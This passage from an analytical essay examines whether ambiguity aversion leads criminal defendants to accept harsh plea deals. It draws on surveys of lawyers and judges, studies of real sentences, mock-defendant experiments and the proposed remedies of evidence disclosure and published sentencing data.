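The three groups' averages did not differ significantly. Defence lawyers named a plea about 12% below the expected sentence from a trial, with no sign that they would accept a harsher sentence than that, as Dan would. This is weaker evidence against Segal and Stein than it looks, because the survey asked for the least severe sentence that would be acceptable. That is the lowest offer a prosecutor would think worth making, but it may be the best deal a defence lawyer could hope for, and a client might accept something much harsher.

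The averages also don't show how strong and weak cases differed. In the version with all three kinds of evidence and a long record, the expected sentence was 10.52 years and the acceptable plea was 8.68. With none of that evidence and a short record, the expected sentence was 2.65 years and the acceptable plea was 3.26. Caution about an unlikely loss could explain why the acceptable plea exceeded the expected sentence in the weak case, and so could a customary minimum for robbery.

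These lawyers and judges disagreed about the odds despite their experience. When a DNA match was the only one of the three kinds of evidence present and the suspect had a short record, their average estimate of the chance of conviction was 55%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so estimates of 30% and 80% were not unusual. Some of this disagreement reflects differences between states and in which files people opened. Still, a defendant who asked several lawyers about the same case could reasonably conclude that the odds were ambiguous.

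Clients don't always adopt their lawyers' view, either. In one of four online surveys in Clatch's *Bargaining for Freedom*, participants who imagined being guilty responded strongly to a lawyer's advice, while those who imagined being innocent were less easily swayed. An experienced lawyer may therefore do less to protect innocent clients from their fear of a trial.

### What real sentences show

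Studies of real cases disagree on whether defendants accept more prison time than they should expect from a trial. According to Bushway and colleagues, Douglas Smith found in 1986 that defendants were about as likely to go to prison after a plea as after a trial, once the possibility of acquittal was included. Bushway and Redlich reanalysed the same data in 2012 and found that pleas matched expected trial sentences on average but often not in individual cases. But David Abrams found in 2011 that the average plea in Cook County, Illinois, was harsher than the expected trial sentence.

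Segal and Stein's argument predicts Abrams's result, but there are other possible explanations. Defendants may be averse to risk, make mistakes, or accept a longer sentence to avoid the legal fees and personal strain of a trial. Those who plead guilty may also face stronger evidence than those who go to trial, in ways that court records do not show. If so, their trials would have gone worse than the researchers estimated.

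Risk aversion is especially hard to rule out because it would produce the same asymmetry. Handling many cases protects a prosecutor from ordinary bad luck as well as from unknown odds, while the defendant has only one trial. Suppose Dan knows that his chance of conviction is exactly 0.6, but the harm of a sentence grows with the square of its length, so each extra year in prison is worse for him than the one before. Risking a 10-year sentence at trial then has an expected harm of 0.6 × 10² = 60. A certain sentence of 7.75 years does the same harm, because 7.75² is also about 60. Dan would therefore accept almost as harsh a plea as the maxmin defendant, even though he faces no ambiguity.

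### Fear of trial when the odds are known

Survey experiments show that people often avoid trials even when they know the odds. Clatch's participants imagined hitting a child with a car while texting. In some versions they had used voice activation, which was legal, and in others their hands, which was a crime. Clatch told them the chance of conviction, for example 5%, 50% or 95%, and they repeatedly chose between a plea and a trial.

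In the surveys that varied guilt, 29% of innocent participants and 41% of guilty ones accepted every plea, including one only three days shorter than the sentence they would receive if they lost at trial. Another 16% of the innocent and 12% of the guilty refused every plea. Participants who blamed themselves for the accident were more likely to plead guilty, whether or not they had broken the law. Because participants were told the odds, these choices can be explained without ambiguity aversion. However, some participants may have doubted those odds, and no participant faced a real sentence.

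In *The Anatomy of a Plea*, Bancilhon, Ottley and Jordan (2025) also told participants the chance of conviction (20%, 50% or 80%), but varied the information about sentence length. In one experiment, some participants saw only the average sentence after a conviction, while others saw how sentences were spread around it. The extra information made no significant difference to their decisions. When participants had only 17 seconds to choose, those given a written description of the spread made choices closer to the ones that would minimize expected prison time. Drawing attention to uncertainty therefore does not always frighten people into pleading guilty. But participants who saw the spread knew how likely each sentence was, so the experiment concerned risk rather than ambiguity.

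The gap between Dan and the prosecutor could also be much smaller than two years, because prison is a loss and aversion to unknown odds was weaker for losses in the urn experiments. If Dan's aversion matched the average of about 3 percentage points that l'Haridon and colleagues found for losses, he would treat a 60% chance of ten years as 63% and accept at most 6.3 years. Students who might lose €20 are a poor guide to defendants who might lose ten years of freedom, but the example shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on assuming that Dan follows the maxmin rule.

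Overconfidence could remove the gap. If Dan wrongly believes that his chance of conviction is between 0.2 and 0.6, the worst case he considers is 0.6, and he refuses any plea above six years even though he is as averse as before. Some defendants do turn down offers that a maxmin defendant would probably accept. In 2003 Weldon Angelos, who faced drug and gun charges, refused a plea deal of 15 years and received 55 after a trial. A risk-neutral maxmin defendant would refuse such a deal only if sure that the chance of getting 55 years was below 15/55, or about 27%. Angelos may have been confident, or may have had other reasons to fight the charges. Cases like his don't show how common overconfidence is, because defendants who accept their offers never reach a trial.

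### Reducing the ambiguity

Drawing on theory, evidence and legal doctrine, Segal and Stein conclude that the asymmetry undermines criminal justice, and they propose a change in the law to correct it. According to Chen, the idea of ambiguity aversion has made the most progress in law. But a defendant's caution may reflect the kind of suspicion that Chen studied rather than ambiguity aversion. That suspicion is often justified, because the prosecutor may hold evidence that the defence has not seen.

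*Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes remedies that would help with either problem. Prosecutors would share all their evidence before a plea, and courts would publish sentences by offence and judge, separating those after a plea from those after a trial. If this information narrowed Dan's range from 0.4–0.8 to 0.55–0.65, the harshest plea he would accept would fall from 8 years to 6.5.

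The article attributes a broader harm to uncertainty than Segal and Stein do. It argues that long sentences and wrongful convictions would exist without plea bargaining, but that an offer lets defendants make a new kind of mistake, by accepting when a trial would have been better or refusing when it would have been worse. The choice is easy when the offer is extremely generous or barely better than the sentence defendants would get if convicted at trial, and hardest in between.

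Dan's expected sentence at trial is between four and eight years, depending on the true odds. An offer below four years is better than the trial at every probability in his range, and one above eight is worse. Between those limits, nobody can say which is better on average without knowing more about the odds. A maxmin defendant accepts every offer in this middle range, and the two years that a prosecutor could exploit are those between six and eight. The article recommends that prosecutors make only offers they believe would clearly leave the defendant better off. Under that rule, a prosecutor who knew no more about the odds than Dan did would have to offer less than four years.

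Ambiguity aversion can make a plea less attractive as well as a trial, because the sentence after a plea may also be uncertain. In the 1970s a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend five years for Paul Hayes, who was accused of passing a forged check for $88, and threatened to seek a mandatory life sentence if he refused. According to the article, the judge could have ignored the recommendation and imposed up to ten years. Hayes refused and received a life sentence, but he was paroled after nine years, so the time he would serve after a trial was uncertain too.

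### Measuring defendants' attitudes directly

None of these studies measured defendants' attitudes to ambiguity. Bushway and colleagues asked lawyers and judges for a single estimate of the odds of conviction, while Clatch and Bancilhon and colleagues told participants what the odds were. A plea decision can show at most the probability of conviction a defendant acts on, and a defendant who acts as if it were 80% may be pessimistic rather than averse to ambiguity.

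A researcher could tell some mock defendants that the chance of conviction is 60% and others that it is between 40% and 80%, then find the harshest plea each group would accept. Risk aversion and fear of the courtroom should affect both groups equally, so if the second group accepted harsher pleas, that would suggest the unknown odds were the reason. To rule out pessimism about where in the range the true chance lies, the researcher could also offer participants bets for and against a conviction in someone else's trial, since an ambiguity-averse person would undervalue both.

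Even if defendants were clearly averse to ambiguity, that would not show that prosecutors exploit the aversion. To test this, the researcher could have other participants act as prosecutors and show some of them the defendants' measured attitudes before any offer is made. If these prosecutors exploit the aversion, they should offer harsher plea deals to defendants they know are averse than to those they know are neutral.
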